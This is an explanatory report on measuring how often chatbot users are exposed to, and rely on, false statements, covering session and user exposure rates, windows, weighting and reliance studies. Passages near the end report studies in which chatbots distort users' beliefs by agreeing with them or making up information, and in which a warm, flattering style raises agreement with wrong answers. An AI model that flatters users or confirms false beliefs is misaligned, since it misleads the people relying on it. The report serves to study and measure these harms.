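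Qwen3 models gave opposite results in the two experiments. On the second set of problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when it was given one wrong draft. The results probably differ because the tasks did. In the running-total test, each turn was a new step that the model could complete without revisiting its old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave the model a failed attempt at the problem it was solving. By analogy, a user who keeps asking about the same disputed fact is more likely to get another falsehood than one who moves on to a new subject.

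A model that makes a mistake may never revisit it. *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had eight models, dating from July 2024 to April 2025, crack a three-digit code by querying several "verifiers", each applying a hidden rule. After a model first reached a wrong conclusion about a rule, the error persisted in 53% of cases for o4-mini-high and 99% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Much of this persistence came from models never stating another conclusion about that rule.

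When the models reached another conclusion in the next round, it was wrong about 65–70% of the time. Among those that stayed wrong round after round, the chance of a further wrong conclusion approached 100% by the fifth round. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as models becoming stuck, but the rise could also come from clustering, since easy errors get corrected early and leave the hard ones. In either case, persistence mainly affects the standing-falsehood rate, because these sessions would already count as exposed.

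Two studies also suggest that errors often begin early in a conversation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced more than 70–90% of the errors in multi-turn tasks to the model's previous responses. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) had six models work through eight-turn conversations on 542 coding tasks, with new requirements at each turn. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost behaviour that had previously worked. The losses were concentrated in the early turns, and the models rarely repaired them later.

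This result is a share of whole conversations, so it is closer to a session exposure rate than HALLUHARD's averages are, although broken code isn't the same as a falsehood. It also shows that the hazard can depend strongly on what the user asks. Requests for error handling and for code that accepts a wider range of inputs were the most disruptive, because the new code had to remain compatible with everything before it. If an evaluator put those requests at turn 7, the losses might come later.

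In some systems, errors appear to shrink as text passes from one model to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three models answered the same question in turn, each seeing the previous answers. Over the course of the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

The models' order may explain much of this. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 (early 2026) always went first and Llama-3-70B (April 2024) always went third, so the effect of revising an answer can't be separated from the effect of changing the model. Factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769, which is hard to reconcile with a large drop in false claims. Jamshidi and colleagues found that some revisions deleted claims or "corrected" true ones. Even a real improvement would matter to a user only if the service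 hid the intermediate answers, because a session in which the user saw the first model's false answer would still count as exposed to a falsehood, however good the last answer was.

Few of these experiments separate conversations that had no errors before a given turn from those that already had some. The error-free histories in the running-total test come closest, but they concern arithmetic. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. A certifier therefore can't take the hazard from this research and will have to estimate it from the service's own conversations.

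### Whether small errors must ruin long conversations

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the simple formula to argue, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", that small errors must ruin a language model's long outputs. These models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If each token independently has a chance *e* of being wrong, an output of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error chance of 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and almost zero for 1,000.

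Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that models do produce coherent text over many pages, so the assumptions must be wrong. In their account only a few "key" tokens, roughly 5–10%, depend on distant context or carry the important facts. The others follow from grammar and the surrounding text, and become easier to predict as the text goes on. They propose the approximation

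P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *k* is the number of key tokens, *e*_key is their error rate, and *e*_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. If *k* grows more slowly than the text, reliability also declines more slowly. If *k* stops growing once the main facts are settled, and *e*_non becomes negligible, reliability levels off. They add that errors cluster, because a model that gets a key token wrong tends to continue with text that is consistent with the error.

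The reply is persuasive against the assumption of a constant, independent error rate per token, but its positive claims are less secure. As Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured *k* and both error rates together on one benchmark, so the predicted curves have not been fitted to data. The idea that *k* levels off also suits a long essay better than a conversation, because an essay may depend on a limited set of facts, while answering a new question at every turn keeps requiring new ones.

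Another objection to LeCun's argument is that models can correct themselves, so one slip need not spoil the final answer. This objection holds for falsehoods left uncorrected, but not for exposure, because a user who has seen a falsehood has still seen it after a retraction. The exposed share can only rise as a session gets longer. How fast it rises depends on the hazards (the chance of a first falsehood at each step, given none so far), and it approaches 100% only if their sum grows without limit.

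With a constant hazard of 1%, 63.4% of sessions are exposed by turn 100, compared with only 12.7% in the beta-binomial example above, which has the same average error rate. That share still approaches 100%, but extremely slowly, because the remaining clean sessions are increasingly those with low error rates. The number of clean sessions declines roughly as a power of the number of turns. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as one of the slower forms of decay, though here it arises from differences between sessions.

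Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. If accuracy per step is constant, small improvements in it greatly increase the length of task that a model can complete. With a constant hazard *p* per turn, half of conversations are exposed after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) turns, which is 69 turns at a hazard of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Raising the share of responses free of consequential falsehoods from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets conversations run about ten times as long before half of them are exposed, though the improvement looks minor on a response-level chart.

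### Comparing services whose sessions differ in length

A service whose users ask one question and leave will usually have a lower session exposure rate than one whose users stay for an hour, even if both use the same model. To compare them fairly, an evaluator can estimate the hazard at each turn and combine the hazards into a curve.

Suppose a service has 1,000 sessions. Ten have a falsehood at turn 1, and 390 end there without one. Nine of the remaining 600 have their first falsehood at turn 2, and 291 end there without one. Six of the remaining 300 have their first falsehood at turn 3.

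| Turn | Clean sessions at start | First falsehoods | Hazard | Exposed share by this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 4.4% |

The crude share is 25 sessions out of 1,000, or 2.5%. The three-turn share is 1 − 0.99 × 0.985 × 0.98, or 4.4%. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, when some patients leave a study before it ends. The calculation includes each session for as long as that session lasts and does not assume that errors are independent across turns.

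The crude share describes the first three turns of these sessions as people used the service. The three-turn share is hypothetical, because it assumes that every session lasts three turns, but it is a better basis for comparing services.

Suppose a second service has the same three hazards, but 800 of its sessions reach turn 2 clean and 600 reach turn 3. It would have 10, 12 and 12 first falsehoods, for a crude share of 3.4%. Its three-turn share is also 4.4%, but a reader comparing the crude shares of 3.4% and 2.5% would conclude that the second service was less truthful.

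To get one figure for a mixture of lengths, an evaluator can apply each service's curve to the same reference mix. If half of the reference sessions have one turn, 30% have two and 20% have three, both services come out at 2.1%. The evaluator should fix the mix in advance, because a developer could otherwise choose one that emphasises the turns where its model does best.

The curve becomes less reliable at later turns because fewer sessions reach them. In the example, the 300 sessions at turn 3 account for about two-thirds of the variance in the three-turn estimate. Extending the curve to turn 20 would add little information if only a few sessions lasted that long.

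The method also assumes that sessions that end early would have had the same hazards as those that continue, which is wrong when leaving is related to error. For example, people with easy questions may leave after one turn while those with difficult ones stay. The hazards at turns 2 and 3 then come mostly from difficult sessions, and applying them to everyone overstates the three-turn share. If the 681 clean sessions that ended early would have had a hazard of 0.2% at each missing turn, the true share would be 2.7%, not the estimated 4.4%.

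The bias can also go the other way if users notice vague answers or minor mistakes and give up just before the model tells them something seriously false. If the sessions that ended early would have had twice the observed hazards, the true three-turn share would be 6.3%. Without any assumption about those sessions, the share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 70.6%.

A user who leaves because of a consequential falsehood does not bias this curve, since the session was already exposed when the user left. Such departures do affect the number of falsehoods per session and the share never retracted, because they end the session before later errors or retractions can occur.

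Evaluators can check for this bias by testing whether sessions that continue differ in topic or difficulty from those that end. If medical questions produce both longer sessions and more falsehoods, evaluators can estimate separate curves for medical and other sessions and combine them in fixed proportions. This removes the bias due to topic, but not the bias due to factors the logs do not record, such as how much the user already knew.

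## Defining the share of users exposed over a period

The user exposure rate is the number of users shown at least one consequential falsehood within the window, divided by the number of users who received at least one response in that window. A session exposure rate doesn't measure how many people saw a falsehood, because one person may have a single session in a week and another may have 20.

In the running example, every response has a 1% chance of containing a consequential falsehood. The formula for sessions therefore also works for all the responses a user receives in a week.

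| Group | Share of users | Responses per user | Users exposed in the week | Falsehoods per user | Share of all falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80% | 2 | 2.0% | 0.02 | 11% |
| Regular | 15% | 20 | 18.2% | 0.20 | 21% |
| Heavy | 5% | 200 | 86.6% | 2.00 | 68% |
| All | 100% | 14.6 | 8.7% | 0.146 | 100% |

Heavy users make up half of those exposed, despite being only 5% of people.

### Who counts as a user

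Companies often report the number of registered accounts, many of which are no longer used. If the example service also had 1,000 dormant accounts, including them would halve the rate to 4.3%. Counting only users who received at least one new response in the window excludes dormant accounts and people who only opened the app.

Accounts don't always correspond to people, since some people keep separate accounts for work and home and some families share one. If every heavy user divided the week evenly between two accounts, the rate per account would be 10.2%, because each of those 100 accounts would still have a 63.4% chance of exposure. If only the regular users did this, the rate would be 7.6%. Counting accounts can therefore overstate or understate the share of users exposed. People who are not logged in cause a similar problem. If the service couldn't link any sessions to the same user,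 every session would count as a new user and the rate would fall to 5.5%, the session exposure rate.

Counting people is better than counting accounts when the service can link each person's accounts and sessions, but privacy rules may prevent this. If the service can't link them, the certificate should label the rate as per account.

### The length of the window

The user exposure rate depends heavily on the window. The next table assumes that the same 1,000 people use the service in the same way every week. It also includes a second model that makes half as many errors.

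| Window | Users exposed, 1% of responses false | Users exposed, 0.5% of responses false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 4 weeks | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| 13 weeks | 37.3% | 25.7% |
| 52 weeks | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| 5 years | 99.6% | 94.1% |

The share of users exposed means nothing without a stated period, since the same service could truthfully publish 8.7% or 72% depending on the period. Long periods also make it hard to tell systems apart. The worse model's share is 1.6 times the better one's over a week, 1.4 times over a year and 1.06 times over five years. In percentage points, the gap widens from 3 to almost 20 over the first year and then narrows. It narrows much sooner among people who use the service more. After a year, nearly 100% of regular users of the worse model and 99.5% of regular users of the better one have been exposed.

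A reader can't convert a weekly exposure rate into a yearly one, because many of the people exposed each week are the same heavy users. Treating each week as an independent 8.7% chance for every user would put the share exposed after 52 weeks at 99%, rather than 72%.

Turnover matters even more. Suppose the regular and heavy users stay all year, but 800 new light users arrive each week and never return. The weekly rate is still 8.7%. Over the year, however, the service has 41,800 users, most of whom receive only two responses, and just 2.5% of all users are exposed. The yearly rate could therefore be 72% or 2.5% with identical weekly traffic, depending on how many people come back.

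The length of the period measured can greatly change how widespread exposure appears. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked a survey of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds. Over about eight months before the 2016 election, 70% had at least one post from a foreign influence campaign in their feeds, and 63% had at least one from the Russian campaign. Yet in each week of the last month, when the Russian campaign was most active, the median user had no Russian posts.

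Facebook's and Twitter's figures could not be compared. Facebook said that 126 million users could have seen Russian content over two years, while Twitter said that people had viewed such content 288 million times in two and a half months. As Eady and colleagues point out, one user can account for many views, so Twitter's figure doesn't show how many people saw the content.

A week is probably the best window for the headline rate. It covers working days and weekends, and it is short enough that the company is unlikely to replace the model partway through. A four-week rate would also be useful for services that people use only occasionally. A falsehood should count in the week when the user was shown it, even if the session began the week before.

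### Reporting a share, a mean or a distribution

The share of users exposed counts someone who saw one falsehood the same as someone who saw ten. The mean number of falsehoods per user, 0.146 per week in the example, includes every falsehood. It also grows in proportion to the window, so a reader can convert a weekly mean into a monthly one if use stays the same. But the mean doesn't show whether the falsehoods reached many people or few.

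The distribution of false responses per user gives both the share of users exposed at least once and the share exposed repeatedly. In the example, 8.7% of users see at least one false response in a week, 3.2% see at least two, 1.6% at least three and 0.3% at least five. A certificate could list all four numbers.

The upper end of the distribution matters if harm comes mainly from repeated exposure. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, suggests that isolated exposures may have little practical effect and that the danger may come from sustained exposure to false news. This is a possible explanation for the study's results, but the study did not test it. It also may not apply to a chatbot, since a single wrong answer about a drug dose can do serious harm.

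Instagram (2024) combined the two measures in an internal 2021 survey that was later made public as a court exhibit. It asked users whether they had met each of several problems in the last seven days, including "false or misleading" content, and if so how often. Multiplying the share of users affected by the average frequency changed the order of the problems. An excess of political posts ranked 12th by share but 7th by the combined score. The analysts counted the top answer, "10+" times, as 10, so the score understated how often the most exposed users met these problems.

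Surveys like this are a poor way to measure falsehoods because people can report only the ones they noticed, so a user who believed a false answer would not report it.

A count of distinct falsehoods per user should include each falsehood only once, even if the model repeats it in several sessions. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* used a similar unit when it estimated that 37 false or misleading articles produced over 16.5 million potential instances of unique user exposure. This total counts each pairing of a user and an article once, so one person could contribute up to 37 instances.

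### Whether sessions or users get equal weight

An evaluator can also calculate a session rate that gives each person the same weight, by finding the exposed share of each user's sessions and then averaging over users. In the example, that share is 2.0% for light users, 3.9% for regular users and 9.6% for heavy users, and the average over all 1,000 people is 2.7%. Counting every session equally instead gives 5.5%, with heavy users contributing 39% of the sessions.

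The two figures differ because the people with the most sessions also have the longest ones. If all sessions were the same length, both methods would give the same figure, since every response carries the same risk.

Biostatisticians call this informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as one patient's teeth or, here, one user's sessions. Its size is informative if it is associated with the outcome. *An Association Test for Ordinal Outcomes in Clustered Data* gives the example of cancer patients, whose number of clinic visits can indicate how severe the disease is. Similarly, harder problems may make people return to a chatbot more often and may also cause more errors.

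Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001) dealt with this by drawing one observation at random from each cluster, analysing the sample, and averaging the results over many draws, so that a cluster of 100 counts no more than a cluster of one. Williamson and colleagues (2003) instead weighted each observation by one over the size of its cluster, which needs less computing and gives the same answer in large samples. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, a review of this work, distinguishes the population of "typical" members, which these methods describe, from the population of all members. In these terms, the 2.7% is a rate for typical sessions and the 5.5% is a rate for all sessions.

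The same choice arises in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) give an invented example in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*. Three clusters have 10 people each and a treatment effect of 5, and three have 100 people each and an effect of 1. The average effect is 1.4 if each person counts equally and 3 if each cluster does. They suggest the average over people for a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, because it gives the effect on the patient population. For a programme meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest. With a chatbot, each user is a cluster of conversations, so the cluster average gives each person equal weight.

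| Rate in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | What share of all sessions on the service contained a falsehood? |
| 2.7% | On average, what share of a user's own sessions contained one? |
| 8.7% | What share of users saw at least one falsehood this week? |

The 5.5% figure suits a certifier who wants to know how often the service fails. The 2.7% figure is closer to what a new customer might expect from one session, if that customer resembles the average user. Neither can replace the 8.7% figure, because neither accounts for how a person's chance of exposure grows with repeated use.

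The choice of statistical method can determine which average is estimated without anyone noticing. Kahan and colleagues warn that mixed-effects models, which are common for clustered data, weight clusters by their size and by how similar their members are. When cluster size is informative, the result can be biased for both averages, even in very large samples. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, a review of published trials, found that 37 trials, over half, used methods that assume cluster size is uninformative. One of those 37 checked its result with a method that does not make this assumption. Three trials in the review reported the size of each cluster. A certifier can easily do better by publishing both averages and the distribution of sessions per user.

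### Messages, views and people

Companies have published per-user and per-message rates together for harms other than falsehoods. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates both rates for signs of distress among users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
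| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are three to seven times the message figures. In the suicide row, the user figure covers explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. That gap would probably be wider if the definitions matched.

The ratio also indicates how much flagged messages cluster among users. If the average user sent 21 messages a week (an invented figure), the first row would imply three flagged messages per flagged user. If every flagged message had come from a different person, 0.21% of users would have been flagged, not 0.07%.

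A small percentage of users can still be many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the 0.07% to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people. OpenAI cautions that the estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changes. It also says its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch enough of these rare cases. False positives are a particular problem for user rates because they accumulate over a user's responses, as real falsehoods do. A judge that wrongly flagged one true response in 1,000 would mark 18% of the example's heavy users as exposed even if the model never said anything false.

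Social media companies mostly count views. Meta's main measure, prevalence, is the share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules, and YouTube's violative view rate uses the same unit. Facebook (2019) explained that content does harm by being seen, and that a few posts get most of the views, so counting posts would mislead. The company estimates prevalence by labeling a sample of the content that people saw. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) reported 10 to 11 views of hate speech per 10,000 content views. Meta still reported prevalence for the first half of 2026 in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

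A view-based rate is practical because the company doesn't have to link one person's views, the rate doesn't rise automatically with a longer window, and an outside auditor can check it. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an auditor's opinion that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated under the specified criteria. This is one of the closest precedents for certifying a falsehood rate. However, the criteria define what the number means, so an audit against them doesn't establish that views are the right unit.

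Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* explains that someone who looks at the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Prevalence is the likelihood that a given view is of violating content, yet the company's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) described it as the likelihood that someone sees such content. A person who scrolls past hundreds of posts has a much higher chance of seeing at least one violating post than the prevalence figure.

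The share of users exposed over a week can be far higher than the rate per view. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) put bullying at 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. In the company's internal survey from late June and early July that year, 31.1% of users aged 22 to 26 said they had seen bullying there in the past seven days, as did 10.6% of those aged 45 and over. The survey used a much broader definition that included insults and leaving people out, so the two sources do not measure the same thing. But they need not conflict, because at 5.5 per 10,000 views, someone with 1,000 views a week would have a 42% chance of seeing at least one case if cases were spread evenly.

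### Counting the people who were misled

Consumer law offers a precedent for rates per person. In US false-advertising cases, the parties often show the advertisement to a sample of likely buyers and ask what message they took from it. A second sample sees a control version without the disputed claim, and the researchers subtract the misled rate in that group to allow for guessing and prior beliefs. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted a survey in which 15% were misled as sufficient evidence of deception. These surveys don't require choosing a period of exposure, because each respondent sees the advertisement in one sitting. They also measure what people came to believe, which is narrower than what they were shown.

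A case against Meta counted people over a long period, but less precisely. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled the public about the safety of its platforms for teenagers. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction for counting violations. The jury had to decide how many people under 18 had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used it if they had been. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

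KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) explains that the total came from two counts for each of 37,500 users. The station describes them as a quarter of the state's teenagers. They are 18% of the 207,800 monthly teenage users the state used for its own request, and 21% of the average of 180,116 teenagers who used Instagram each month from 2018 to 2024. The jury did not explain its figure in court, and one juror told LAist that it was a compromise. An evaluator with usage logs and a definition fixed in advance can produce a much better figure.

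In August, the judge also found that Meta's prevalence reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users, partly because the reports were hard to find. The judge cited expert testimony that the reports reflect Meta's ability to detect problems and give teenagers too little information about what users experience. The ruling suggests that a company can regularly publish a rate per view and still fail to tell people about their own risk, though the judge did not find that such a rate is always inadequate.

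### Heavy users and products that people use more

In the running example, heavy users receive more falsehoods only because they receive more responses. In real services, the risk per response may also rise with use. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) followed 16,442 accounts matched to US voter records. They counted links to political pages in the posts that reached each account, whether or not the person read them. They classified whole publishers as fake news sources and did not check individual stories.

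One percent of the accounts received 80% of the links to fake news sources. These sources made up 5.0% of all political links when the researchers pooled everyone's feeds, but only 1.18% of the average person's. The second figure leaves out the most extreme 1% of accounts, which explains part of the difference. Among the rest, people with ten times as many political links had about twice the proportion from fake news sources, and so about 20 times as many links from those sources. Eady and colleagues similarly found that 1% of users received 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts.

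Use in the running example rises tenfold from light to regular users and again from regular to heavy users, so the same pattern is easy to apply. If the risk per response doubled at each step while 1% of all responses were still false, heavy users would receive 84% of the falsehoods, up from 68%. The user exposure rate would fall from 8.7% to 6.8%, because more of the falsehoods would go to people who were already exposed.

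Chatbot falsehoods may be less concentrated than this. Some people on Twitter choose to follow unreliable sources, whereas few people want wrong answers from a chatbot. But heavy users may have longer conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Those safeguards concern users in distress, so the statement is only indirect evidence about falsehoods.

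Developers could reasonably object that a user exposure rate is unfair to useful products. If everyone in the example used the service twice as much, the rate would rise from 8.7% to 13.0% without any change in the model. The rate also creates bad incentives, because a developer could lower it to 7.5% by limiting heavy users to 100 responses a week, or to 5.3% by attracting another 1,000 light users.

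But harm grows with use, because someone who receives two falsehoods a week has more chances to act on one than someone who receives one a year. An estimate of the harm to the public should account for this. The heavy user in the example also gets 198 responses without a consequential falsehood, and might have found worse information elsewhere. A user exposure rate leaves out these benefits, so it can't show whether people are better off using the service.

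Publishing the rate by band of use answers most of the objection. The certificate could give the share exposed among people who received 1 to 9, 10 to 99, and 100 or more responses in the week, along with the number of people in each band. Readers could then see the high risk to heavy users and whether the model does worse than another at a similar level of use. To compare services by a single figure, the evaluator can apply each service's band rates to the same fixed mix of users, much as the previous section did with session lengths, so that attracting more light users would not improve a service's result.

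The bands have to be fairly narrow. If 1% of responses contain a falsehood, a person who receives 2 responses has a 2.0% chance of exposure and a person who receives 9 has an 8.6% chance, though both fall in the lowest band above.

Falsehoods can also affect which band a person is placed in. Someone who gets a false answer on Monday and gives up on the service counts as a light user for that week, which raises the rate among light users and lowers the rate in the other bands. The evaluator can avoid this by assigning people to bands by their use in the preceding four weeks, with a separate band for new users.

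## Deciding whether to weight claims by how much users rely on them

The exposure rates defined so far count a falsehood whether the user acted on it or skimmed past it. A certifier could instead weight each claim by how much users rely on it. Weighting can change which of two systems looks more truthful, and reliance is harder to measure than exposure.

### Seeing, believing and acting

Reliance can mean either believing a falsehood or acting on it, and a user may do one without the other. Someone may believe a wrong date for a battle and never use it, or doubt a chatbot's directions but follow them because they have no others.

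Severity is separate from reliance and measures how bad the result would be if the user did rely on the claim. Most people would believe a wrong release year for a film, with little harm. Many would question a strange drug dose, but it could badly injure the few who took it. The certificate's rules already use severity to decide which falsehoods are consequential, so a reliance weight should leave it out to avoid counting it twice.

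The gap between seeing a claim and adopting it can be large. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models from 2024 or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home.

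The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenario directly, but in 66–73% of conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition, a lower share than in the control group.

Participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If every listed condition had come from the model, participants would have kept about 69% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the incorrect ones. These shares are rough because some people will have added their own ideas, and an incorrect suggestion is not always a false statement. Still, they suggest that people drop many of a chatbot's claims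 but are not much better at dropping incorrect claims than correct ones.

People can also trust an adviser more without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT first, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

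This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chatbot and the human advisers suggested similar amounts when they suggested one at all (£36.70 and £35.90 on average). People who trusted the chatbot more therefore had little reason to behave differently. But a certifier with only the trust ratings would have expected an effect on behaviour that the experiment didn't find.

### Two weighted measures

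Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that the user relies on claim *i*, and let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the claim is a consequential falsehood and 0 if it isn't. An evaluator can then calculate either of two figures:

Weighted ratio = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Relied-on falsehoods per session = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / number of sessions

The weighted ratio, called the reliance-weighted rate, estimates what share of the claims users rely on is false. The count estimates how many falsehoods users rely on in an average session.

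Suppose two systems each make 1,000 claims over 100 sessions. For each system, 900 claims are background remarks, which users rely on 5% of the time, and 100 are decisive claims, such as a direct answer to the user's question, which users rely on 80% of the time.

| Type of claim | Claims | Relied on | False in system A | False in system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 900 | 5% | 27 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
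| Decisive | 100 | 80% | 1 (1%) | 6 (6%) |

The weights add up to 900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.8 = 125. System A's weighted falsehoods total 27 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.15, and system B's total 9 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.25.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted share of claims that are false | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Weighted ratio | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Relied-on falsehoods per 100 sessions | 2.15 | 5.25 |

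System B looks nearly twice as truthful as system A when all claims count equally, but system A does better when claims are weighted by how much users rely on them, because most of its falsehoods are in remarks that few people use.

The certifier can rank the two systems without knowing the exact weights. If users rely on 5% of background claims, system A has the better weighted ratio whenever they rely on more than 18% of decisive ones. So the certifier only needs to know that users rely on decisive claims more than 3.6 times as often as background claims. Sorting claims into types needs more care, because if the judge labelled two of system B's six decisive falsehoods as background, B's weighted ratio would fall from 4.2% to 3.0%.

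The two measures respond differently when trust changes. Suppose that when the systems were new, users relied on 2.5% of background claims and 40% of decisive ones, and that both figures have since doubled. The weighted ratios have stayed at 1.7% and 4.2%, because doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator. But the number of relied-on falsehoods has doubled, for system B from 2.6 to 5.25 per 100 sessions, even though the system's accuracy has not changed.

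The ratio can improve while more people are misled. If users came to rely on every claim, all the weights would be equal and system B's ratio would fall to its unweighted 1.5%, but its relied-on falsehoods would rise from 5.25 to 15 per 100 sessions.

Both calculations above assume that users rely on false claims as often as on true ones of the same type. If users caught half of the decisive falsehoods, system B would have 2.85 relied-on falsehoods per 100 sessions and a ratio of 2.3%. A certifier should therefore try to measure reliance on false claims specifically.

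### Asking users and reading logs

The easiest way to measure reliance is to ask people whether they believed or used an answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. They point out that people can also rely on a system to save time or work.

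Self-reports can still help show what makes a falsehood believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information. One example, according to McVerry (2026) in the Penn State news article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot wrote in a more conversational style.

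Some participants also saw a warning icon, a button they had to click to check the information, or an optional version of that button. The icon alone made no difference. Credibility fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, but this can't explain the results for those who had to click. The study measured ratings after a single exchange, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on the advice.

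People may not know what persuaded them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw plain answers and others saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening compliment. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high in the warm version. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided what to trust. The effect of warmth was not significant across right and wrong answers together, so the finding needs confirming.

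An evaluator who has the service's logs can instead look for signs of reliance in real use, without interrupting users. For example, a user may ask a follow-up question that assumes the claim is true, paste the model's code back with changes, or say they sent a message the model wrote.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied this approach to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, randomly sampled from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to classify the rest. They distinguish the potential to distort a user's beliefs, as when the model confirms a delusion or makes up information, from "actualized" distortion, in which the user visibly adopts the false belief. Signs of actualized distortion included users ending relationships, confronting supposed conspirators,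 and writing that the model had opened their eyes.

Severe potential for such distortion appeared in 0.076% of all conversations and actualised distortion in 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045–0.052%). The researchers looked for actualised distortion wherever the potential was moderate or severe, so dividing the second figure by the first (63%) does not give the share of severe cases that led to false beliefs.

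Sharma and colleagues analysed patterns in 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. If those were all such conversations in the sample, the conversion rate would be roughly a tenth, since the 0.048% is about 720 conversations.

That tenth probably underestimates reliance, because many users believe something or act on it without telling the chatbot. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who described the consequences in a later chat. They regard their figures for actualised distortion as a likely lower bound.

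The study also covers something different from ordinary factual errors. The model most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. A certifier can borrow the method but shouldn't treat 0.048% as the share of conversations in which users rely on a falsehood.

User ratings would not have revealed these cases. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with signs of actualised belief distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

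Traces are also easier to find in some kinds of use than in others. A programmer who relies on a wrong function name will often return with an error message, while someone who takes a wrong dose may never mention it. If an evaluator set weights from traces alone, programming mistakes could count for more than medical ones because programmers keep talking to the chatbot. The evaluator would also find more evidence of reliance on a model that ends each reply with a question than on one that doesn't.

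### Experiments with true and false advice

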